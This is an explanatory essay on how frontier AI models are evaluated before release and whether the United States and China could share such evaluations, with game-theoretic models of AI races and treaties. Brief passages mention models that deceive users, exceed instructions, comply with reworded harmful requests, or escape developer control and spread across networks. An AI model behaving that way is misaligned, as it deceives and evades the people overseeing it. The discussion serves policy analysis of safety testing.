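# Shared pre-deployment evaluations of frontier AI and their value for international coordination

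## What shared pre-deployment evaluations are and what they are meant to achieve

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before its release. Developers run such tests on their own models, and since 2023 several governments have set up bodies that run them too. An evaluation is shared when its methods, its results or access to the model pass between states or between rival developers. Most sharing so far has been among allies, or among companies under one government. A harder proposal is for rival states to share evaluations, above all the United States and China. Its supporters expect that two governments with the same evidence of danger would find it easier to agree on restraint (slowing, pausing or withholding the development or deployment of some models) and to keep their agreement.

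### What the tests look for

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. There are two main reasons to test such a model before release. First, its abilities come from training on very large amounts of data rather than being programmed one by one, so the developer has to find out afterwards what it can do. Second, release is hard to undo. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with a copy can keep running it.

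Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do if misused or acting on its own, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Tests of behaviour measure what the model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users or goes beyond its instructions. Tests of safeguards measure how well its refusals, filters and monitoring hold up against people trying to get round them. A good result on one type of test is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model may be able to attack a network and refuse when a user asks plainly, but comply when a user finds the right wording.

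A hypothetical but fairly typical capability test checks whether a model can break into computers without expert help. The testers build practice machines on an isolated network, plant a weakness in each, and hide on each a string of characters, the "flag", that only a successful intruder can read. They time human professionals attacking the same machines to measure how difficult each one is. The developer then gives the testers access to a near-final version of the model, preferably with refusals switched off, since a refusal would hide an ability. The testers connect the model to software that lets it type commands, read the output and try again, up to a fixed limit. A program checks the flags the model submits. People then read the transcripts to find broken tasks, shortcuts that did not involve a real break-in, and refusals that the program counted as failures. The testers send the results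 to the developer, who compares them with a threshold set in advance and releases the model, adds safeguards or holds it back.

Suppose this model succeeds against the hardest machine on one attempt in ten. Testers who try once have a 10% chance of seeing it succeed. With ten independent attempts the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and with thirty it is about 96%. This is the evaluation's detection rate, the probability that it finds a dangerous capability that is present. The detection rate depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full capability. The number of attempts is only the simplest part of that effort. A foreign government can therefore conclude little from a model's failure on the test unless it also knows how hard the testers tried.

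### Four degrees of sharing

In the most limited form of sharing, rivals share only their evaluation methods, including how they design tasks, how many attempts they allow, how they score results, and what they count as adequate elicitation. Neither side gets access to the other's models or learns anything about them, but each can test its own models better, and perhaps produce reports that both sides interpret the same way. Sharing methods still carries risks, because a detailed test for weapons knowledge is partly a list of the knowledge that matters, and a developer that has the test questions can train a model on them.

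Sharing results goes further, because one government tells the other what level a particular model reached on a particular test. The receiving government learns something about a rival's model but has to take the tester's word for it.

In joint testing, several parties test the same model. The American and British institutes did this in 2024 with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and a wider network of government institutes has since run joint exercises. A party that runs the test itself doesn't have to rely on someone else's report, but it still has to trust that the supplier provided the right model.

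The most far-reaching arrangement would be for rivals to test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with their own tests in the summer of 2025, but only on models that were already public. Between rival states, testing has only been one-sided. In 2025 the American testing body published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It didn't need Chinese consent because anyone could download the models' weights. There is no public record of two rival states opening unreleased models to each other. This is because such access, though it would give a government the best evidence it could get, would also let it study the other side's most valuable technology.

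### What states might coordinate on

Advocates of more sharing have different purposes in mind. The most modest is warning, in which one government alerts the other when one of its models has caused a serious incident or seems likely to cause one soon. The sender risks embarrassment and may reveal a weakness, but nobody has to hand over a model.

A common risk threshold is a shared definition of "too dangerous". In the example above, two governments might agree that a model counts as dangerous if it takes over the practice network in more than half of its attempts. They could agree on this without promising to act when a model crosses the threshold, though a threshold without consequences would be much less useful.

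The most ambitious purpose of shared evaluations is to support mutual restraint. Instead of racing, each side slows down, pauses or withholds models on condition that the other does the same. This kind of agreement requires states to give up the most and is the easiest to break, because a state that secretly continues development gets ahead of one that has stopped.

These purposes require different amounts of sharing. Exchanging methods might be enough to draft a common threshold. But to hold back a model of its own based on what a rival's model can or cannot do, a government would need at least the evaluation results for the rival's model, and quite possibly access to it.

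### Who tests now

The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers, and it added to these agreements in 2026. The White House framework of August 2026 is also voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, also depends on developers' cooperation for access to models before release.

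China takes a different approach. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. Under the technical standard behind the filing, companies test their models against a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Most of the risks it lists concern content, such as politically forbidden material, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, is guidance rather than law and covers a wider range of risks. Its 2025 edition already included loss of human control over AI.

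The tests that Chinese law requires mostly measure different things from those that American developers accept voluntarily. A Chinese filing, for example, contains little information about whether a model can attack a network. This difference could be a reason to exchange methods, since each side has something to teach the other. It also means that two governments could both report that a model had "passed its safety evaluation" after checking almost entirely different things.

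### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), and the first round took place in the United States in September. According to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it. Both men also lead on trade, and the two countries have used their trade consultations to prepare for the next round.

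Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington. The White House then announced that they had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to call the technology "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The summit closed without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit.

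The first public mention of testing came on 10 November, when Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the prepared text. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he listed three expectations for the dialogue. One was that the two sides would "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The others were human judgment in command of the technology and a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

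Read literally, this is the lowest degree of sharing, since "best practices" are methods. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods, but they had not yet done so, and he did not promise results, joint tests or access to anyone's model. The alert channel was further along, since the presidents had already agreed to it, but it lacked detail. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a common threshold for a "serious" incident, each government also decides for itself which incidents to report.

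Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, though the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The most specific outcome came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report of that interview, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention testing practices. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military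 SI* noted that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

The next round of the dialogue was the natural place to exchange testing practices. According to 聯合新聞網, the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. There is no confirmation that the round took place or that anyone exchanged anything about testing there.

Meanwhile, the rivalry continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. Trump told reporters on 20 November that the two countries could work together on safeguards, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global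 Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Such statements are compatible with an incident channel but much harder to reconcile with mutual restraint, which neither government has publicly offered in these talks.

### The case for sharing, in four premises

Exchanging testing practices falls far short of agreeing to hold models back. People who think the first could lead to the second are relying on an argument with four premises, which they usually leave unstated. Restraint requires all four to be true, but an incident channel can do some good even if several are false, because a warning doesn't require anyone to give up a model. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%.

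1. Uncertainty blocks restraint. Governments race at least partly because they do not know how dangerous the models are, or disagree about it. If both saw the danger clearly, each would hold back provided that the other did. The premise is false if governments would see the danger and race anyway, because the prize is large or because much of the harm would fall on others.

2. Tests remove enough of that uncertainty. Evaluations find dangerous capabilities often enough, and rule them out firmly enough, to change what a government decides. A test with a 10% detection rate would not do this, however widely the testers shared it.

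3. Rivals believe the results. A government that hears from its competitor that a model is dangerous, or safe, changes its mind accordingly, even though the competitor may have reasons to lie. A country in the lead could exaggerate a danger to make others stop, and a country that wants to release a model could play one down.

4. Obligations can be checked. Once two states have promised to test their models, or to withhold those that cross a threshold, each can find out whether the other is keeping the promise, and can find out early enough for a response to make a difference.

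## AI catastrophe as a global public bad

A state may know exactly how dangerous a frontier AI system is and deploy it anyway, because it receives the whole benefit of deployment while other states bear part of the risk. This economic explanation of racing does not depend on uncertainty, whereas the first premise in the case for sharing evaluations is that uncertainty keeps states from showing restraint.

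Economists call something a public good if nobody can exclude others from it and one person's use leaves no less for the rest. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as global examples in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A global public bad is a harm, or a risk of harm, that falls on all states whoever causes it and that none can opt out of. Examples would include a pandemic that someone started with a model's help and an AI system that escaped its developer's control and spread across the world's networks. Many other harms from AI are not global public bads. If a badly tested model makes errors in one country's welfare system, most of the damage stays in that country, and its government has enough reason to fix it.

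Each company pays for its own safety measures, but the benefits go to everyone. Blomquist and colleagues therefore expect each company to rely on what the others spend, and companies as a group to spend too little on safety. In terms of harm, the same problem is called the hazard externality, the part of an actor's risk that falls on others and that the actor therefore ignores.

### A model of two states

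Suppose two states each decide, once, whether to deploy a powerful AI system. Deployment raises the deploying state's welfare by b = 1 unit. Each deployment also adds a probability p of a catastrophe that would lower each state's welfare by L = 10 units. If both states deploy, the probability of catastrophe is about 2p. (If the risks are independent, the exact figure is 2p − p², which at p = 0.07 is 13.5% rather than 14%.) These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

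A state that deploys gains 1 and raises its own expected loss by pL, or 10p, so it deploys if p is below 0.10. The other state's choice does not affect this calculation, because the other's deployment adds 10p to the first state's expected loss whether or not the first state deploys. Each deployment also raises the other state's expected loss by 10p, which is the hazard externality. The two states' combined expected loss rises by 20p for a gain of 1, so a deployment is jointly worthwhile only if p is below 0.05.

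This gives three regions:

- For p below 0.05, both states deploy and both gain. At p = 0.02 each ends up with 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.
- For p between 0.05 and 0.10, each state deploys although both lose by it.
- For p above 0.10, neither deploys, because a state would lose from its own deployment even if it cared nothing for the other.

At p = 0.07, in the middle region, the payoffs are as follows, with State 1's first:

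| | State 2 holds back | State 2 deploys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 holds back | 0, 0 | −0.7, 0.3 |
| State 1 deploys | 0.3, −0.7 | −0.4, −0.4 |

State 1 is better off by 0.3 if it deploys, whatever State 2 does. The same is true of State 2, so both deploy and each ends up with −0.4, when each could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this kind of payoff ranking to people who want their country to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work). The paper disputes the ranking, arguing that racing makes the rival more likely to race and that the prize may be smaller than advocates of racing think.

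Both states in the table already know that p is 0.07, so a test confirming it would change neither state's decision. In this region, the premise that uncertainty blocks restraint is therefore false. An agreement that each state could enforce, or different payoffs, would change their decisions. For example, a charge of 10p on each deployment would make each state pay for the harm it does to the other. At p = 0.07, deploying alone would then have a payoff of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

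With n states, each state still deploys when p is below b/L, because it counts only one nth of the harm it causes. Deployment is jointly worthwhile only when p is below b/(nL). With ten states, the joint threshold falls to 0.01 while the private one stays at 0.10, so the range of p in which every state deploys and all of them lose is nearly twice as wide as with two states.

Few states can build frontier models, but a global catastrophe would harm every state. If two states can deploy and eighteen others can only be harmed, with L = 10 for each of the twenty, the risk threshold for deployment is 0.005 when everyone's losses are included. The two rivals could both benefit from agreeing to deploy at risks up to 0.05, but they would still impose a large risk on everyone else.

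### Sum, weakest effort or best effort

The basic model adds up the risks from separate deployments, as with carbon emissions, where a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. In this model, restraint by one state is useful on its own, and at p = 0.07 it cuts the total risk from 14% to 7%.

Other public goods depend on the weakest effort. A dyke around an island protects nobody if one stretch is too low. In the model, this means that a single deployment creates the whole risk q and a second adds nothing. With q = 0.15, if State 2 holds back, State 1 would get 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 from deploying, so it holds back too. If State 2 deploys, State 1 gets −1.5 by holding back and −0.5 by deploying, so it deploys. Restraint by one state alone achieves nothing, but mutual restraint is stable once both expect it. This is an assurance problem, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does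 and to deploy if it does not. The prisoner's dilemma disappears because, for q below 0.10, both states gain when both deploy.

The prisoner's dilemma can return if being first brings a reward. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear the full shared cost c, so this too is a weakest-effort model. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but also makes it bear c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, the expected reward rises by 2. At c = 1, each country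 accelerates whatever the other does. At c = 3, the game is an assurance problem, and mutual caution can hold.

Sometimes only the best effort counts. If one laboratory found a reliable way to keep powerful systems under control and everyone adopted it, the other laboratories' failed attempts would do no harm. A single rich state might then pay for all the work out of self-interest. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for states in this position. They also point out that some safety work advances capabilities, which gives its owner a reason not to share it.

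No experiment settles which of these patterns fits AI, and the answer probably differs between dangers. The weakest-effort pattern better describes misuse of published weights, because one state's safeguards don't help once someone elsewhere has published an equally capable model. For loss of control over separately developed systems, adding the risks is a reasonable start. But if both states train their models in similar ways, the models may fail for the same reasons and in the same circumstances, so the second deployment adds less than p. Safety research resembles a best-effort good only if all developers adopt the results, because the weakest effort matters again if the least careful developer leaves a method out.

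### The prize for being first

The basic two-state model has no reward for being first. Suppose a state that deploys alone also takes an amount w from its rival in markets, influence or military advantage. Each state then deploys up to p = (1 + w)/10, so with w = 1 this threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.20. The joint threshold stays at 0.05 because w is only a transfer between the two states. The reward therefore extends the range in which both states lose from 0.05–0.10 to 0.05–0.20, adding cases more dangerous than those in the original range.

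*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a detailed scenario to estimate how much of a real race would come from the prize and how much from the hazard externality. The players are AI companies in one country ("labs"), so the figures don't describe the United States and China, though the two incentives also exist between states. The paper builds on earlier race models, including a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the value of arriving first can weaken safety, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), in which two firms choose their speed while a safety threshold rises.

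Three identical labs are developing AI through a takeoff period. It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research into more capable models. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. The monthly hazard, meaning the rate at which catastrophe occurs, is

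(danger of the current capability level + danger of the current speed) × e^(−S),

where S is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research multiplies every later hazard by about 0.36. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. If there is none, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value. Labs that arrive earlier have better odds, and a head start of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

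In this model, the case for restraint depends on the assumption that time produces useful safety knowledge. A slower lab reaches each capability level with more of that knowledge but spends longer there. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure to risk, and even an industry-wide rule would not slow them down.

If all three labs are moving at full speed, delaying one more month together would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A single lab that waits a month achieves a third of that, about 0.0275. Waiting lowers its expected payoff by 0.25% because the payoff comes later, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse. These losses offset the benefit, so no lab has a reason to slow down. Under a common rule, all the labs wait together and their odds stay the same. Each lab then loses only the 0.25%, and the benefit is more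 than thirty times as large.

The racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The best common rule would limit this share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the probability to 6%. That would nearly stop capability research, and the labs would finish even that soon only because their computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay the labs by at most a year, the probability would still be 47%.

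The risk is thus 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. If Gan removes the contest by awarding the prize at random, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. But if Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The contest's share depends on the order because the effects of the contest and the hazard externality multiply. A lab that counts a third of its hazard acts as though every gain from speed were three times as large. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap and the hazard externality for 35%.

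All of this rests on scenario assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose 50% research. A large role for the contest was therefore partly built in. Gan also repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed:

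| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe probability under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Value of one more month of delay, as a multiple of its cost under the common rule | 33 | 6.9 |
| Contest's share of the gap, contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, hazard externality removed first | 39% | 20% |
| Contest's share, average of both orders | 65% | 44% |

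In the lower-risk case, the hazard externality explains 56% of the gap on average, more than the contest does. The calculation doesn't work when the risk is below about 12%, because discounting and the hazard externality then push labs past 50% research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10%. Those estimates aren't directly comparable because they aren't conditional on a fast takeoff, but a reader who believes them for this scenario can't use the split between contest and externality.

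If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, it achieves 27% of the rule's risk reduction. Its rivals slow only from 50% to 35% research. A pledge by all three labs would not hold without enforcement, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan leaves the question of how to detect cheating to separate work on agreements between countries.

### Why audits alone do not slow the race

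Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls on their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and does not limit the speed of development.

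Suppose the audits lead every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power. Because development is now safer, each month of delay prevents less harm, but arriving first is worth as much as before. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, the maximum in the model. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, but it would be 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed.

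If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would be 63% at an unchanged pace, but the labs speed up, which raises it to 66%. In the cases Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Audits therefore lower the risk, quite substantially in the first case, but they don't change the labs' reason for racing.

Pre-deployment evaluations closely resemble these audits. If Gan's reasoning also applies to states, two governments could test each other's AI systems thoroughly, fix the problems they found and race as hard as before, unless a bad result limited what either could do next. This inference from Gan's model is incomplete. The labs in it already know the hazard, so the model can't show how new evidence of danger would affect them.

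Gan's other remedy is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance a shared frontier, so each would bear the full hazard it added. In the model, this slows the labs to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which the model omits. Sharing test results would not slow labs in this way, because a lab can know what a rival's model can do without knowing how to build it.

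### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

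This resembles the middle region of the two-state model, where deploying brings −0.4 and holding back while the other deploys brings −0.7. Acting alone looks more promising in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, and all can end up better off. In Gan's model, the response depends on the prize. When the prize is small relative to what each lab keeps anyway, rivals speed up if one lab slows down slightly. A government that hopes to lead by example would need to know which case it is in, and it cannot learn this from either model.

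A bleaker conclusion comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, who argues that a larger catastrophe does nothing to deter a race. Two players can deploy AGI worth V at a cost I. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise both players lose D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- for the player who deploys: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the player who follows: −(1 − π)D

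The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. With I = 1, π = 0.9 and D = 10, leading is better once V passes 1.1, but the leader's expected payoff is positive only above 2.2, and the players' combined expected payoff only above 3.3. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It runs from 1.1 to 2.2 in this example, and from 1.1 to 12.2 if D is 100. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

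The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on what each player sees as the alternative to deploying. Tan compares leading with following, which assumes that somebody will deploy. At V = 1.5 and D = 10, the leader gets −0.65 and the follower −1, but if neither deploys, both get 0. A player who expects the rival to wait therefore does better by waiting too. This makes the suicide region an assurance problem in which Tan assumes the bad outcome. In the two-state model, by contrast, a state that holds back always reduces the total risk by p, and both states hold back if the danger is large enough.

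Tan defends the assumption by describing a game already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default, and contrasts it with Abraham and colleagues' game, in which countries are still choosing whether to race. Tan also accepts that a player who could verify that its rival was far from deploying would weigh the full risk again. The model's bleakness therefore depends at least as much on what each side believes about the other as on the size of D.

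Tan proposes two remedies. The first requires the deploying player to post collateral of 2D, which it loses if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. The second guarantees the follower a share of the prize. With I = 1, π = 0.9 and D = 10, a share of one third is enough to delay deployment until it benefits the two players together.

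### The cost of holding back

In all these models, states give up little by holding back if everyone agrees to do so. The main objection is that they may give up a great deal, because AI could speed up economic growth and medical research for decades, and a state that holds back would lose or delay some of those gains. The economist Charles Jones has studied this trade-off between growth and existential risk. According to Currie, whose student thesis adds a race to the problem, Jones models how a benevolent planner would develop AI when it brings both extra growth and a risk to humanity's existence. Such a planner has no rival, so even a perfectly coordinated world might accept some risk.

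In the two-state model, the objection concerns the values of b and L, and the thresholds depend only on their ratio. If the benefit is 4 instead of 1, the joint threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.20 and the private threshold from 0.10 to 0.40. Deploying at p = 0.07, which was a mistake before, is now clearly right for both states. If the benefit stays at 1 but each state's loss from a catastrophe is 100, the thresholds fall to 0.005 and 0.01.

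Benefits can also cross borders. A drug that AI discovers in one country will eventually cure people in others. If each deployment also gives the other state a benefit of 1, deployment is jointly worthwhile up to p = 0.10, which is where each state would stop on its own, so the middle region disappears. For restraint to be the better joint choice, the harm that spills over must therefore exceed the benefit that spills over.

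One reply is that restraint usually delays b rather than eliminating it. In Gan's main scenario, the common rule adds a delay of 51 months, which reduces the final value by about 12% at the paper's discount rate of 3% a year, but raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to 94%. However, Gan's calculation leaves out what customers would have gained in those months, and someone who dies before a cure arrives loses the benefit entirely. Tan treats the loss from delay as finite and recoverable, and the loss from ruin as unbounded. Taken literally, an infinite L would forbid deployment at any p above zero, however large the benefit, and few people would accept that for any technology.

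States may also disagree about b and L, and a better test wouldn't resolve this. Suppose two governments both accept that p is 0.07. The first thinks a catastrophe would cost each state 10, so it expects each to lose 0.4 if both deploy. The second thinks it would cost each state 5, so it expects each to gain 0.3. The second government has no reason to want a pause, even though it agrees with the first about the evaluation.

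## When shared information about risk helps, and when it does harm

So far, both states in the two-state model have known p, the probability that one deployment causes a catastrophe. Real governments do not know p, and a shared evaluation would be partly an attempt to find it out. Whether the result helps them depends on what they believed before and whether they can bind each other to a joint decision, and in some cases even a perfectly accurate test leaves both worse off.

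### The value of information

The value of information is the parties' expected welfare when they act after seeing a result, minus their expected welfare when they act without it. For a lone decision-maker, this value cannot be negative if the test itself costs nothing. Someone who sees a weather forecast can always ignore it, so on average the forecast leaves them at least as well off. A state with a rival can also ignore a result, but the rival may still act on it, so sharing the result can do harm.

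*The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that public information can do harm if it arrives before people have insured one another. Suppose one farmer's crop succeeds only in a wet year and another's only in a dry one. Both kinds of year are equally likely, and a successful crop is worth 100. If the farmers agree in advance to split whatever grows, each is sure of 50. If a perfect forecast comes out first, the farmer whose crop will succeed refuses to share it. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 or nothing. The average is still 50, but farmers who dislike risk are worse off. Hirshleifer also pointed out that foreknowledge can be valuable to the one person who gets it first, even when it is worth nothing to society.

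### Three tests in the two-state model

In each example below, p has two equally likely values, and a test reveals the true one to both states. Unlike real tests, these tests make no mistakes. A state deploys if it expects p to be below 0.10. If both states deploy, each gets 1 − 20p, and if neither does, each gets 0.

Suppose first that p is either 0.02 or 0.14. The average is 0.08, so without a test both states deploy and each expects a payoff of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. With the test, they deploy at 0.02 and get 0.6 each, and they hold back at 0.14 and get 0. Their average payoff rises to 0.3, so the test is worth 0.9 to each state. Neither state has to promise anything, because at 0.14 each holds back out of self-interest.

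If p is either 0.03 or 0.09, the test is worth nothing. Both values are below 0.10, so each state deploys whatever the result. Each gets 0.4 at the lower value and −0.8 at the higher one, which averages −0.2, the same as it could expect without the test.

If p is either 0.07 or 0.15, the test does harm. The average is 0.11, so without a test both states hold back and get 0. With the test, they still hold back at 0.15, but a result of 0.07 removes the fear that had kept them from deploying, so they both deploy and get −0.4 each. The test is therefore worth −0.2 to each state on average.

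The results change if the two states can make a single binding decision. They then deploy only if they expect p to be below 0.05.

| Possible values of p | Separate decisions: without test | With test | Value of test | Joint decision: without test | With test | Value of test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 or 0.14 | −0.6 | 0.3 | +0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| 0.03 or 0.09 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
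| 0.07 or 0.15 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With values of 0.02 and 0.14, the test achieves as much as a binding agreement could, since the states end up with 0.3 either way. With 0.03 and 0.09, the test is worth 0.2, but only if there is an agreement. So a government that sees no point in testing because nobody would act on the result may be right today, but a treaty could make the test useful.

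Information can hurt the rivals because each one's expected payoff jumps from about −1 to 0 when their shared estimate of p rises past 0.10 and both stop deploying. A lone decision-maker's payoff has no such jump, because it stops deploying at the point where deploying and holding back are equally good. If fear is holding both states back, a reassuring result helps them when the true p is below 0.05 and hurts them when it is between 0.05 and 0.10. For example, if the possible values of p are 0.03 and 0.19, the average is again 0.11, but the test is worth +0.2.

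If both states are already deploying, however, a perfect public test cannot hurt them in this model. They either carry on as before or stop because p is above 0.10, where stopping is better for both. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly offered restraint, so the harmful case seems less pressing now than it would if both were holding back mainly out of fear.

Two states in the harmful case might do better to agree not to test at all, but such an agreement would be hard to sustain. If State 1 tests in secret and deploys when p is 0.07, it gets 0.3 half the time, or 0.15 on average. State 2, which hasn't tested and holds back, gets −0.35 on average. If State 2 also tests, each gets −0.2, so State 2 is better off testing too. Each state therefore wants to test whatever the other does, although both would prefer that nobody tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma created by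 Hirshleifer's gap between the private and social value of information. It suggests that ignorance is an unreliable way to keep states from deploying, even where it benefits them.

### Learning in environmental treaties

The closest developed theory concerns treaties on pollution, which is also a global public bad. No world government can force countries to sign, so economists look for treaties that members keep out of self-interest. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Members of a treaty choose their emissions jointly, while each outsider chooses its own. A treaty is internally stable if no member gains by leaving and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. In the early models, stable treaties typically had only two or three members, because other countries preferred to leave the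 emission cuts to them.

In a model of a treaty on AI deployment, news of greater danger makes the treaty smaller. Suppose each of ten states can gain 1 by deploying, and each deployment causes every state an expected loss of 0.3. Treaty members decide together, and the other states deploy. Three members would deploy, because each deployment brings them a gain of 1 and a combined loss of 0.9. Four would hold back, because their combined loss would be 1.2. If one of the four left, the other three would start deploying again, and the one that left would get −2.0 instead of −1.8. A fifth state would go from −0.8 to −1.5 by joining, so the treaty stays at four members. If each deployment instead causes every state an expected loss of 0.9, two states are enough to make holding back worthwhile, and the stable treaty shrinks to two.

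Free riding is less of a problem with two states than with ten. At p = 0.07, if one state leaves a two-member treaty, the other deploys too, and the first state's payoff falls from 0 to −0.4. But this holds only if the other state finds out in time to respond. A state that can leave in secret gets 0.3, at least for a while.

*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) models three countries that don't know how the benefits of reducing pollution will be divided among them. They can reach a broader agreement if they negotiate before they find out, because they have the same interests until then and different ones afterward.

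In the two-state model, let p be 0.07, and suppose both states know that a catastrophe would cause one of them a loss of 14 and the other a loss of 6, but neither knows which. Each then expects to lose 10 in a catastrophe, so both gain from a binding treaty that gives them 0 instead of the −0.4 they expect if both deploy. Now suppose they learn their shares before signing. If both deploy, the more exposed state gets 1 − 0.14 × 14 = −0.96 and the less exposed one gets 1 − 0.14 × 6 = 0.16. The less exposed state therefore refuses to sign. The treaty was a form of insurance, and like the farmers, the states would both accept it without a payment only before they knew who would need it. They can still agree afterwards if the more exposed state pays the other for restraint. It would pay up to 0.96, and the other would accept anything above 0.16.

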